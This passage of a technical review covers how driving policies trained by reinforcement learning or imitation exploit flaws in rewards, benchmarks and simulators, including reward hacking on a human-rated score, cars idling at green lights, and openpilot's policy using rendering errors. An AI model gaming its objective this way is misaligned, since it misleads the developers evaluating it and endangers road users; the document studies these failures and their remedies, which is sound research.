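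Most of these projects use group relative policy optimisation, a method borrowed from language models. The network generates several paths for the same scene, and a scoring function rates them. Training makes paths that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. With scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4, the first path becomes more likely and the last less likely. If all the paths score the same, the network learns nothing from that scene. A penalty for moving away from the original network usually limits the changes.

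The reward is often a benchmark's own scoring formula. NAVSIM, a widely used test built on recorded drives, combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress into one number, and many teams train directly on it. Any flaw in the formula therefore affects both the training and the test. Yang and colleagues warn that such a combined score can rise because the policy has exploited an easy component, and recommend reporting the components separately. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about combining safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance into a single reward.

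The reward also affects how a network distributes its attention. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares three rewards with the same architecture and training data. The share of attention on the planned route differed by a factor of two between two of the rewards. Changing a reward weight can therefore alter more than the behaviour the change was meant to correct, though this result does not show that either policy drove badly.

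*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes training by reward as often unstable and heavily dependent on reward engineering. *OPTED* (2026) attributes the heavy computation to the number of trial steps, each of which needs new simulated camera images. Many teams therefore use shorter or simpler simulations, which leave less time for unintended behaviour to appear.

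### Two loopholes in a human-rated score

Asking people to judge driving avoids the need to write a formula for good driving. For a benchmark from the robotaxi company Waymo, human raters rated up to three alternative paths in each scene. A model's Rater Feedback Score depends on how closely its five-second path matches the rated paths. The paths that the human drivers took score 8.13 on average.

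In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the Chinese car maker Li Auto, identified two loopholes in using this score as a training reward. First, the formula checks the path only at 3 and 5 seconds. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 20 metres between those points, and swerving in that stretch does not lower the score. Second, the formula compares the path with each rater's path and keeps only the best result, so a model can specialise in whichever highly marked path is easiest to match in the training scenes.

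To close the first loophole, they scored the path at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds. For the second, they replaced the best match with a weighted average. The score at time a becomes

Rₐ = Σ wₚ · yₚ · dₚ,ₐ, with wₚ = exp(τ·yₚ) / Σ exp(τ·y_q)

where yₚ is the mark for rater path p, dₚ,ₐ shrinks as the model's path moves away from it, and τ sets how strongly the weights favour high marks. Suppose there are two rater paths with marks of 9 and 6, and τ is 0.3. The weights are then 0.71 and 0.29. A model that matches the second path perfectly and the first hardly at all (d = 0.2) scored 6 under the old rule and scores about 3.0 under the new one. Matching the first path perfectly and the second hardly at all scores about 6.7, down from 9. The policy cannot influence the weights, because they depend only on the raters' marks.

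Lu and colleagues trained on 338 recorded sequences and tested on 100 others, using Waymo's standard score for every test. The starting model scored 7.696.

| Training reward | Points checked | Best test score |
|---|---|---|
| Best match (unchanged) | 3 and 5 s | 7.990 |
| Best match | 1 to 5 s | 7.965 |
| Weighted average, τ = 1.0 | 3 and 5 s | 8.147 |
| Weighted average, τ = 1.0 | 1 to 5 s | 8.130 |
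| Weighted average, τ = 0.5 | 1 to 5 s | 8.097 |
| Weighted average, τ = 0.3 | 1 to 5 s | 8.211 |
| Plain average | 1 to 5 s | 7.834 |

The full method gained 0.515, of which 0.221 came from changing the reward. The weighted average accounts for that 0.221, since checking more points slightly lowered the score in both direct comparisons. Those lower scores are not evidence against the extra points, because the test still measured only at 3 and 5 seconds and could not detect whether a model had stopped swerving in between.

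The differences are also small for a test on 100 sequences, especially since the researchers used those same sequences to choose each version's best training checkpoint. The scores for τ = 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 show no trend, which suggests that a gap of about 0.1 could be due to chance.

The problem was clearer in a variant whose 16 proposed paths for a scene all followed one predicted manoeuvre, such as turning left. Its score on the training sequences kept rising to 8.156, while its test score peaked at 7.864 and then fell. Lu and colleagues call this the standard signature of reward hacking. The scoring formula was the same on both sets, so the policy had fitted its behaviour to the ratings of particular scenes. The test score of the main version, which proposed two paths for each of eight manoeuvres, fell only modestly after its peak.

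### What happens when a term is missing

In *PerlAD*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner they had developed with Xiaomi's car division. It learns to choose a path by imitation and one of 13 target speeds by reinforcement learning. A simplified simulation without camera images then covers the next two seconds. They trained the planner with a four-term reward and with versions that lacked one, two or three terms. The reward subtracts 30 points for hitting a vehicle, 50 for a pedestrian and 10 for a traffic cone. It subtracts 10 or 30 for crossing a solid line. Progress along the path adds at most 1 point, and a distance term penalises departures from the recorded drive.

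The closed-loop tests used ten difficult routes from Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive's driving score ranges from 0 to 100 and combines route completion with traffic violations.

| Terms in the reward | Driving score | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 53.58 | 0.83 |
| Distance, collision | 63.54 | 0.41 |
| Distance, collision, lane | 67.26 | 0.21 |
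| Collision, lane, progress | 65.66 | 0.31 |
| All four | 74.00 | 0.09 |

When the reward contained only the distance term, the car hit something about every 120 metres. Staying close to a recorded drive is a poor substitute for avoiding collisions, because a small difference in speed can put the car where another vehicle is. But removing the distance term from the full reward also worsened the results. Gao and colleagues explain that the term covered behaviour they had written no rule for, such as slowing down at stop signs.

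Removing the progress term from the reward raised the collision rate from 0.09 to 0.21, which is surprising for a term worth so little. Part of the increase may occur because a hesitant car covers fewer metres, so each collision adds more to the rate per distance driven. With ten routes, the order of the rows is more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

Even without the progress term, the distance term gave this policy a reason to move. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 paper, *Imitation Is Not Enough*, whose reward contained only penalties for colliding and leaving the road. Under that reward, standing still would be optimal in traffic that reacts to the car. The policy drove anyway because it was also trained to imitate people, and because the surrounding cars replayed recordings and would have run into a stationary vehicle. The flaw in the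 reward would have appeared only if the training method or the traffic had changed.

### One term instead of many

Jaeger and colleagues found another loophole in the reward used to train Roach, a popular CARLA planner from 2021. The reward adds up terms for matching the speed, position and heading that a hand-written planner would choose. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward. CARLA's lights stay red for longer than they stay green, and some policies learned to remain stopped through the green and wait for the next red. Many stopped doing this with more training, but the final policies still approached green lights unusually slowly.

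Their replacement reward is

rₜ = RCₜ × Π pₜ − T

where RCₜ is the percentage of the route covered in that step, and each factor p falls below 1 during a minor infraction such as speeding. A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the trip. T is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise. A car that covers 0.5% of the route while a factor of 0.8 applies therefore earns 0.4. The whole route is worth 100 points at most, and waiting earns none.

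This reward would still fail the preference check that Knox and colleagues applied to earlier work. Ignoring discounting, a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, and one that stays parked scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty T small so that an untrained policy would not learn to avoid driving. A car that crashes therefore loses mainly the points for the rest of the route, which are only 2 if it has completed 98%.

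On 36 routes with frequent hazards, the new planner reached a driving score of 64, compared with 22 for Roach. An imitation-trained planner scored 62. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it received advance information about each hazard.

The gap of 42 points overstates the effect of the reward. Better training settings alone raised Roach's score to 34. At the original batch size (the number of driving steps behind each update of the network), the simple reward scored only 21. When the researchers quadrupled the batch size, it rose to 38, while Roach's reward fell to 2 because the policy settled into not driving on many routes. The rest of the improvement came from training on 30 times as much data, which requires large batches. The simple reward was better mainly because it could use more computation, so a team with little computing power could reasonably have rejected it.

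Stronger optimisation exposed different problems in the two experiments. In Pan and colleagues' merging task, stopping on the ramp scored higher than merging. Under Roach's reward, standing still was a local optimum, so small changes to the policy lowered the score even though good driving would have raised it. Only correcting the reward can fix the first problem, but the second may disappear with further training, as waiting at green lights did in many policies.

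### Learned judges and ranked objectives

The fault in these cases may lie with the hand-written sums, in which case a reward learned from examples of good and bad driving would remove it. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with about a billion parameters to judge a proposed path from the front camera image. They then used its judgements to refine a driving policy, which they tested on Bench2Drive.

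| Reward used for refinement | Driving score | Routes completed without violations | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned judge | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Hand-written rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rules plus two learned terms | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The learned judge helped, but less than the rules it had learned to reproduce. It was most useful for following navigation commands and obeying red lights and lane markings, which the rules did not cover. It correctly classified whether a path was free of collisions 80.6% of the time. If it is wrong equally often on unsafe paths, it approves about 19% of them, and training will then reinforce those paths. When used to pick the best of four paths from another planner, it raised the NAVSIM score by 0.2 points, out of a possible gain of 2.7.

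*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the problem in general terms, splitting a learned reward into true quality and a spurious feature that people happened to favour in the training examples. Optimising the reward increases both, and in one worked example this lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward had looked accurate in training.

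In Chen and colleagues' table, comfort falls as the driving score rises. Their training formula included comfort, but that term was almost always at its maximum in the recorded drives, so it may have given the optimiser little information about how to improve comfort. Some of the loss may also have a more innocent cause, since a car that reacts to hazards has to brake. Gao and colleagues list several imitation-trained planners with high driving scores and comfort values between 20 and 26.

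Ranking the objectives is a more radical change. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner recommended it in their 2024 review, and Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues built a policy that does it in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026). The policy separately estimates how each action will affect safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Starting with safety, it discards the actions that are clearly worse than another and compares the rest on the next objective, so progress can never compensate for a collision.

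At simulated intersections without traffic lights, ranking safety first raised the success rate from 74% to 82% in light traffic and from 43% to 64% in the densest, compared with a policy trained on a weighted sum. Collisions in the densest traffic fell sharply, from 54% of trips to 35%, but were still common. A ranking only helps if the policy can predict which actions will cause a crash, and in dense traffic it often could not.

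Ranking the objectives replaces the weights with tolerances, which still need tuning. To keep a strict ranking from leaving the car parked, Abouelazm and colleagues treat two actions as equal on an objective if they differ by less than a tolerance. The results above used a tolerance of 0.2. At 0.4, success in the densest traffic dropped to 46% and collisions rose to 51%, which removed nearly all of the benefit.

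Better objectives therefore solve only part of the problem. Several new objectives improved the driving, sometimes a great deal. But the simple reward did so only with large batches, and checking more points of the path did not raise the test score. Each new objective also added a number to tune or a judge that makes mistakes, and none made a policy good at predicting other vehicles.

### From simulated cars to products

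In a simulator, researchers can establish that a given reward and training method produce a given behaviour, because they can rerun the training with one reward term changed. Nobody outside a car company can do this with its product. Companies rarely publish their rewards, so a loophole in Roach's reward is no evidence that a car on sale has the same loophole. Production cars also contain hand-tuned controllers and safety checks, which may suppress a policy's unintended behaviours or introduce new ones.

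The collision rates do not transfer to real roads either. Jaeger and colleagues' routes are 1 to 2 km long and contain between 5 and 21 staged hazards, more than most drivers meet in months. Their planner also received the true positions of all other road users instead of camera images. A car that had to detect them from images would probably do worse on the same routes. Jaeger and colleagues say that reinforcement learning will matter for real cars only once someone demonstrates the transfer from simulation, which they left to future work.

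Most of the experiments concern slow city traffic. Gao and colleagues capped the target speed at 12 metres per second (43 km/h). Jaeger and colleagues' planner averaged 16 km/h, and they did not address problems specific to highways, where drivers often use adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Some policies may also exploit flaws in the simulator, which would make them look better than they are.

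Yang and colleagues found few tests on real vehicles, and these were hard to compare because the cars, sensors, scenarios and measures differed. The simulated cars also had no supervising driver. An attentive driver might have prevented many of the collisions at the intersections, but one who had come to trust the system might have reacted too late. The figures therefore cannot be converted into a crash rate for a Level 2 car.

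## Experiments on driving policies trained to copy human drivers

A policy trained by imitation can match the recorded drivers' commands very closely in ways that stop working once it controls the car.

### A policy that never starts

Suppose a recording shows a car that waits at a red light for 299 frames and starts moving in the 300th, when the light turns green. A policy that ignores the camera and repeats the previous action is right in 299 of the 300 frames, or 99.7%. An open-loop test always supplies the human driver's previous action, so the policy makes one mistake and is right again in the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the policy repeats its own previous action, which was to stay still, so the car never moves.

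Another policy might respond to the light but misclassify it in 2% of frames. It would usually pull away within a frame or two of the green light, but its open-loop score would be only 98%, lower than that of the policy that cannot drive.

In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) examined 100 hours of simulated driving and found that steering and acceleration barely changed from one moment to the next 69% of the time. They use the term "copycat problem" for policies that repeat their previous action.

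### More information, worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gave an early account of such shortcuts. It describes two hypothetical policies that learn from the same images of the windscreen and dashboard, except that one has the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The unmasked policy learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. But the light is an effect of braking, so on the road it comes on only after the car has braked, and nothing prompts the policy to start. The masked policy has to learn to brake for the real reason, such as a pedestrian.

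The telltale symptom is that a policy drives worse when given extra information. As evidence, de Haan and colleagues reprint results from a study by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The study trained two identical networks on overhead images and also gave one of them the car's past positions. Perplexity measures how poorly a network predicts recorded actions it did not train on, so lower is better.

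| Policy | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the recordings better but needed more than twice as many interventions. The spreads are wide, and the comparison alone does not show why history made the driving worse.

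De Haan and colleagues reproduced the pattern in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, they printed it as a number in a corner of the screen. The policy trained with the number predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

Their remedy is to find the true causes by experiment. They first split the input into n factors, any of which may cause the expert's actions, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network with randomly chosen factors blanked out, so that it can act on any set. Then they run it with different sets, record the total reward of each run, and fit a linear model that estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the reward. With Pong's 30 factors there are over a billion sets, but the linear model needs only one weight per factor. In a second version, an expert says what to do in the states where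 the network's actions differ most between sets.

On two simple control tasks, the first version identified the true causes within tens of runs. On Pong and one other game, it matched a policy that had never seen the extra number. The version with expert questions failed on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues did not try either version on driving. The first would require letting policies with the wrong inputs drive, presumably in a simulator, and scoring them with a reward. Imitation avoids the problem of designing that reward.

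### Cars that stay stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found that a policy driving in the CARLA simulator had learned a shortcut. The policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. In the training data, a stationary car nearly always remains stationary in the next frame, so the policy learned to associate low speed with no throttle. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again. The researchers called this the inertia problem and counted trips that timed out after the car had stood still for at least the last eight seconds.

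More training data could make a policy perform worse. When the training data increased from 10 hours to 100, the success rate on empty roads in an unfamiliar town and weather fell from 91% to 55%, and the share of trips that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%. All the data came from one town, so the extra hours added much more ordinary driving and waiting than new situations.

The size of that increase is uncertain. In the unfamiliar town with familiar weather, timeouts fell from 13% to 8%. Of two policies that differed only in their random seed, one tended to run into other vehicles and the other often stopped for no reason. But a separate comparison that averaged four training runs for each amount of data supports the general finding that the inertia problem grew with more data.

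Some of the reward-trained CARLA policies described in the previous section also stayed stopped at green lights, because of a flaw in their reward. Codevilla's policy showed outwardly similar behaviour, but it was trained without a reward, so the problem could not be fixed by correcting one.

Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which made it more likely to detect visual signs of whether the car should be moving, such as free road ahead. In the unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to start. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a network that first learns to decide between stopping and going. This greatly reduced the problem,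 but a few cars still got stuck at traffic lights. In busier traffic, the movement of other vehicles could prompt a stuck car to start again.

### The same past with different destinations

Ordinary recordings make it hard to detect a policy that just continues the car's past motion, because where a car goes next depends heavily on what it was just doing. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a closed-loop benchmark to weaken this link in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*. They took 3,888 scenes from Waymo's public driving data, each with one second of past motion. A search program looked for other routes the car could have taken by changing lane, turning or going straight, and placed a goal on each one at the same distance as the original goal. This produced 9,096 cases. A policy that continues its past motion does the same thing whatever the goal, so it fails whenever the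 goal lies on another route.

The experiments tested a network trained by imitation, which predicts six possible paths, and a version that combined its learned features with reinforcement learning. A trip counted as complete if the car came within 2 metres of its goal.

| Policy | Goals | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, most likely path | Original | 51% | 12% | 4% | 33% |
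| Imitation, most likely path | Varied | 21% | 14% | 4% | 61% |
| Imitation, path nearest the goal | Varied | 31% | 16% | 9% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Varied | 4% | 33% | 56% | 7% |
| Both | Original | 58% | 27% | 14% | under 1% |
| Both | Varied | 50% | 22% | 27% | 1% |

The fall from 51% to 21% overstates the effect of copying. The imitation network predicts paths from past motion, the map and other vehicles, but not the goal, so even a network that interpreted the scene perfectly would often go the wrong way. Zhou and colleagues call that comparison unfair, so they added the version that follows the predicted path that ends nearest the goal. They do not report how this version did with the original goals, so it is unknown how much of its low score comes from copying. The last column also includes cars that drove safely to somewhere other than the goal.

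Adding reinforcement learning raised completion from 31% to 50%, but the share of trips that ended in a collision or off the road rose from about 25% to 49%. The combined policy received the goal as an input and a reward for approaching it.

### When the shortcut is an exact solution

In the red-light example, copying is wrong once in 300 frames, so training penalises it at least a little. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut in robot-arm control that makes no errors in training. A large pretrained model proposes an action b, and a small module adds a correction Δ. When a human operator takes over and chooses action h, the module learns to output the difference, h − b.

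Suppose b is 3 and h is 5, so the correct output is 2. If the module receives b as an input, it can produce 2 by copying the 3 with its sign reversed and learning the 5 from the camera images. The arm then carries out 3 + (5 − 3) = 5. The module has cancelled the large model and is doing the whole job by itself. Guo and colleagues prove that this is built into the training problem, because the module's error is

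Δ − (h − b) = (b + Δ) − h

The right-hand side is also the error of a stand-alone policy b + Δ that copies the operator directly. Every best correction therefore corresponds to a best stand-alone copy. This holds for any set of training data, so collecting more data does not remove the shortcut.

The small module now has to learn the full task from a few takeovers, in situations where the large model had already failed. Guo and colleagues therefore withhold b and give the module only the size of the planned movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding the module raised success to 95%, but when the module also received b, success was only 40%. Even with b, the pad covered more of the target on average than with the large model alone (51% against 39%).

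The theorem shows that the two training problems are equivalent, but not that the result must be bad. With enough takeovers and a large enough module, the module would be a good stand-alone copy of the operator. More data could therefore make the shortcut harmless without removing it. Guo and colleagues also distinguish their case from the stopped car, where speed happens to predict the action but is not part of the training target. In a car, their argument would apply to a learned module that receives an existing planner's output and corrects it.

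### Wrong causes or unfamiliar states

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute that mistaken causes are to blame. In their view, the policy makes a small error, which changes what it sees next and leads it into states that the training data hardly cover. Relying on the previous action speeds this up, because once the policy brakes by mistake, its input contains a braking action, so it brakes again.

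Suppose a policy makes T = 1,000 decisions on a trip and has a probability ε of 1 in 10,000 of getting each one wrong in familiar conditions. If it recovers from every mistake immediately, it makes Tε = 0.1 mistakes per trip on average. If the first mistake instead leads to states where it is wrong for the rest of the trip, that mistake results in about 500 wrong decisions on average, and the expected number per trip is about 50. The general worst-case limit is T²ε, here 100, so doubling the length of the trip can quadruple the errors.

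Expert corrections can slow this growth in errors. In the standard method, DAgger, the policy drives, an expert says what to do in each state the policy reaches, and the developer adds these answers to the training data and retrains the policy. Errors then grow in proportion to T, provided that the consequences of a single mistake are not too serious. But human experts find it hard to give steering commands for a car they are not controlling.

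Spencer and colleagues argue that some problems can be solved without asking human drivers for new answers. If the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the human drivers did, ordinary imitation makes at most TCε errors, which is 0.5 in the example with C = 5. A developer can then use a simulator to find which states the policy visits and give more weight to recordings of those states. This fails for states the drivers never reached, which may include standing at a light that has been green for ten seconds, since attentive drivers have left by then.

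The quadratic growth is also only a worst case. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) cites newer theory in which, under suitable assumptions, the errors of plain imitation grow much more slowly with trip length.

Spencer and colleagues object that, in the tasks used by de Haan and colleagues, the policy could observe everything that influenced the expert. There were therefore no hidden confounders, which are unobserved common causes that make two things occur together. With unlimited data covering every state and a network able to represent the expert, plain imitation would then learn the right policy. They also report that they reran some of the experiments that had given weak results, using better optimisation and different networks, and got reasonable results. On common benchmark tasks, plain imitation came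 close to the expert in nearly every case, scoring 3,258 on a simulated hopping robot, for example, against the expert's 3,554. Those tasks were too easy to settle what happens in driving.

They concede that an unobserved confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data. An experiment can separate the two explanations by having the policy make a single decision, so that no earlier error can have led it into an unfamiliar state. If it still fails when a hidden cause changes, drift cannot be responsible. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* contains such an example, a one-off choice of route. Suppose recorded drivers choose their route after hearing a traffic report that the policy never receives, and a roadside display usually agrees with the report. The policy learns to follow the display. If the display later stops agreeing with the reports, the policy chooses badly at its first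 decision.

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), the flawed policies scored 0.721 and 0.688 under the original conditions, against 0.750 for the expert. Ordinary testing could easily miss a gap that small. After the hidden cause changed, methods for correcting drift could not help, because the policy's rule was wrong even in familiar states. A policy that learns the wrong cause can therefore fail without drift, but this does not show that wrong causes explain the stopped cars in CARLA.

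Chuang and colleagues came closer to testing driving itself. They tested an ordinary imitation policy that sees six earlier frames, using recorded moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going. They then replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. With this change, the policy chose to stop in 40.9% of cases, although there was no reason to stop in the current scene. A policy trained with their own method did so in 16.2%. The test ran on recorded data, so the policy's own errors could not have accumulated. Spencer and colleagues could still reply that a frozen history taken from a moving car is an unfamiliar input.

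De Haan and colleagues agree that a shortcut does harm only when conditions differ from the training data. The practical disagreement is whether to change the policy's inputs or collect data in the states it reaches. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking factors such as data coverage, history length and training choices before blaming a failure on imitation itself.

### How well the remedies work

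Chuang and colleagues compared many of the remedies on the same CARLA routes. The figures are completed trips out of 100, in the same town and weather as the training data.

| Training method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| Current frame and six earlier ones | 67.1 | 34.1 |
| Random removal of earlier frames | 70.1 | 35.6 |
| Training the network to hide its previous action | 58.0 | 31.2 |
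| More weight on moments when the action changes | 74.4 | 41.9 |
| 150,000 expert corrections | 69.7 | 42.7 |
| Memory trained to predict changes in action | 78.1 | 52.0 |

Dropping history entirely gave the worst result in Chuang and colleagues' experiment, whereas it had improved the driving in Wang's. Chuang and colleagues withheld the car's speed, so a policy with a single frame could not tell how fast the car or anything else was moving. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) notes that Yann LeCun and colleagues chose single frames for an early steering network to avoid the shortcut. The paper's own car-following system keeps several frames but masks out features irrelevant to the task.

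The most successful method in the table uses two networks. The first takes the history and learns to predict the change in action, which is zero for a policy that just repeats its previous action. The second takes the current frame and the first network's internal features, and outputs the action. The first network failed every trip when it drove alone.

It is less clear whether predicting changes accounts for the improvement. When the history network instead learned to predict the previous action, the information the method is supposed to remove, the policy still completed 47.0 trips in dense traffic. Results varied between training runs by about 5 trips for that version and 2 for the full method. Much of the gain over 34.1 trips may therefore come from separating the two networks.

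Expert corrections added 8.6 trips in dense traffic and 2.6 in regular traffic, but both differences are within or close to the variation between runs. So many corrections should arguably have helped more if unfamiliar states were the whole problem. Asking the expert targeted questions may be more efficient. On the simulated hopping robot, DAgger needed tens of thousands of expert answers to match a policy that de Haan and colleagues obtained with far fewer. Disturbing the expert's driving also covers unfamiliar states and takes less effort. Codevilla and colleagues occasionally pushed the steering off course during data collection and trained on the expert's recovery. This teaches a car to return to its lane, but it provides no examples of a car that should have started moving and did not.

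Choosing inputs by their causal role has shown large gains, though the choice itself may explain little of the improvement. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) compressed an overhead view into 128 variables and kept the two that statistically helped to predict speed, both of which described nearby vehicles. Compared with an earlier imitation method, trips in which the car got stuck fell from 40% to 6%, and collisions fell from 25% to 14%. But a version that kept all 128 variables got stuck on 4% of trips and had a collision rate of 18%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the design. Samsami and colleagues also warn that a car that starts more readily has more chances to hit something, so they judge methods by the sum of the two rates.

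Papers from 2025 and 2026 still treat the problem as unsolved. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) lists methods that hide the car's own state or remove the vehicle ahead during training, so that the planner cannot depend on them. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) proposes a planner in which one branch makes a decision from the surroundings before information about the car's own motion enters.

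According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a policy can achieve competitive driving scores using only the vehicle's motion and navigation commands, with no view of the road. Newer planners that use vision-language models score better in closed-loop tests, but it is unclear whether they reason about the scene or have learned shortcuts from the language.

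## A driver-assistance product whose policy exploited its training simulator

comma.ai has published both a shortcut that its driving policy learned and the repair. The policy steered openpilot in simulation by using drawing errors in the simulated images instead of the road. Real camera images have no such errors, so on a real road the policy did not correct its position.

### Why openpilot needed a simulator

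Policies that only copy recordings tend to drift out of the lane. In *Imitation Learning*, comma.ai's founder George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), recalls an early one that did so after about ten seconds. The company uses a straight lane to explain the problem. A driver who is 10 cm off centre will most likely carry on straight ahead, so a policy that predicts the most likely human path goes straight too. Wind or steering lag then pushes the car a little further out, and the policy doesn't steer it back.

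The policy therefore needs examples of a car in the wrong place and of how to steer back. comma.ai made these from ordinary recordings. Its simulator redraws a recorded image as the camera would have seen it from a different position, for example half a metre to the left. The policy learns to steer from there towards the path that the human drove, which counts as the right answer wherever the simulated car is. The policy's own commands help determine the car's next position, as in a closed-loop test.

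The 2021 version of this simulator treated everything in the image as lying flat on the road, which worked for small movements and badly distorted the image for large ones. By *openpilot 0.9.0*, comma.ai had moved to a version that estimates the distance to each point in the scene. If the camera moves sideways by s metres, a point at distance Z moves across the image by

image shift = f·s / Z

where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels. The simulator moves every point by the calculated amount and fills in whatever the original camera could not see.

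### How the drawing errors gave away the answer

Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and the software estimates that a tree is 25 metres away when it is really 20. If the camera moves half a metre sideways, the tree should shift by 25 pixels, but the simulator shifts it by 20, an error of 5. Moving the camera one metre doubles the error to 10 pixels, and moving it to the other side reverses the error's direction. If the camera stays on the human's path, the image is the original recording and has no error.

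The size and direction of the errors therefore indicate how far the car is from the right path and on which side. Goff and colleagues list other flaws in the redrawn images, including badly filled gaps, and reflections and lighting that look wrong from the new position, especially at night. A network can learn to detect these distortions more easily than it can learn where a person would drive, and either method produces the right steering in the simulator. Images from a real road don't have these distortions, so a policy that relies on them steers as if the car were already on the ideal path.

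comma.ai called these models "cheaters". Some of the effect may have reached customers, since the notes for a later release credited better "anti-cheating methods" with making the car hug less, presumably meaning that it stayed less close to one side of the lane. The copying policies in the previous section picked up their shortcuts from human driving. Here the shortcut came from the simulator that comma.ai had built to cure a weakness of copying.

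One precaution was to keep the movements small, typically below 4 metres according to Goff and colleagues. A lane on an American highway is about 3.7 metres wide, so this range barely covers a lane change. Even with small movements, the rest of the scene follows the recording, so a neighbouring vehicle does not react if the simulated car swerves towards it.

### Limiting the image features with noise

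The fix relies on training the policy in two parts. A vision network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a second network turns the features into a driving path. comma.ai trained the vision network on unaltered recordings, froze it, and trained only the second network in the simulator. Unaltered recordings contain no redrawing errors, so training did not reward the vision network for detecting them. But comma.ai's tests indicated that the features still contained traces of these errors, which the second network could use.

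comma.ai therefore limited how much information the features could carry. Its first method added a penalty for information to the training objective. According to *openpilot 0.9.0*, the weight of this penalty needed careful tuning, and it restricted the information only on average, so individual images could exceed the limit. The replacement scales the features to a fixed overall strength during training and adds random noise to each number. A standard result in communication theory then gives the most information that one number can carry, in bits:

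C = ½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

A number with a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 can carry ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, so 700 such numbers can carry 700 bits. At a ratio of 15, each number can carry 2 bits, so 350 are enough. At a ratio of 0.1, a number can carry only about 0.07 bits. comma.ai set the total to about 700 bits per frame. The overall signal strength is fixed, so the vision network can make one piece of information stand out from the noise only by weakening others. Training strengthens whatever helps to predict the path, and faint traces of the redrawing errors are lost in the noise.

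Even so, 700 bits are more than enough to hold the information a policy needs to exploit the simulator. Recording a sideways position within 4 metres of the path, to the nearest centimetre, means distinguishing about 800 values, which takes fewer than ten bits. The limit works only because those bits did not help the vision network with the task it was trained on. If comma.ai had also trained the vision network inside the simulator, the network could have kept them and dropped something less useful.

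A tighter limit also removes useful details of the road. The release notes in *commaai/openpilot v0.9.0* describe 700 bits as a tenfold increase that made the model "dramatically more accurate". The developers were therefore loosening the limit while trying to prevent the policy from using the shortcut again. They tested the policy on images redrawn with different depth-estimation algorithms, because a policy that relied on one algorithm's mistakes should do worse with another's. This test could miss flaws that all the algorithms share, such as misplaced reflections.

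### Three policies compared

Goff and colleagues compared a policy trained only on recordings with two policies trained in simulators. One simulator redraws images, and the other generates them with a neural network. The policy trained only on recordings had the lowest open-loop error, at 0.361, compared with 0.369 and 0.394 for the others. But it passed only 5 of 24 closed-loop tests of whether the car settled in the centre of its lane, while both simulator-trained policies passed all 24.

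A developer who chose by open-loop error would have picked the policy that failed 19 of the 24 tests. The differences in that error were 2% and 9%, small enough to look like a minor loss of accuracy. They may even result from better driving, because a policy that steers back to the centre departs from the path of a recorded driver who stayed slightly to one side.

The lane-centre result is strong evidence that training on recordings alone was inadequate, but it does not show which simulator was better, because the policies trained in each reached the maximum score. Passing 24 tests also does not establish high reliability. A policy with a 10% chance of failing each test would still have about an 8% chance of passing all 24.

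### What time engaged leaves out

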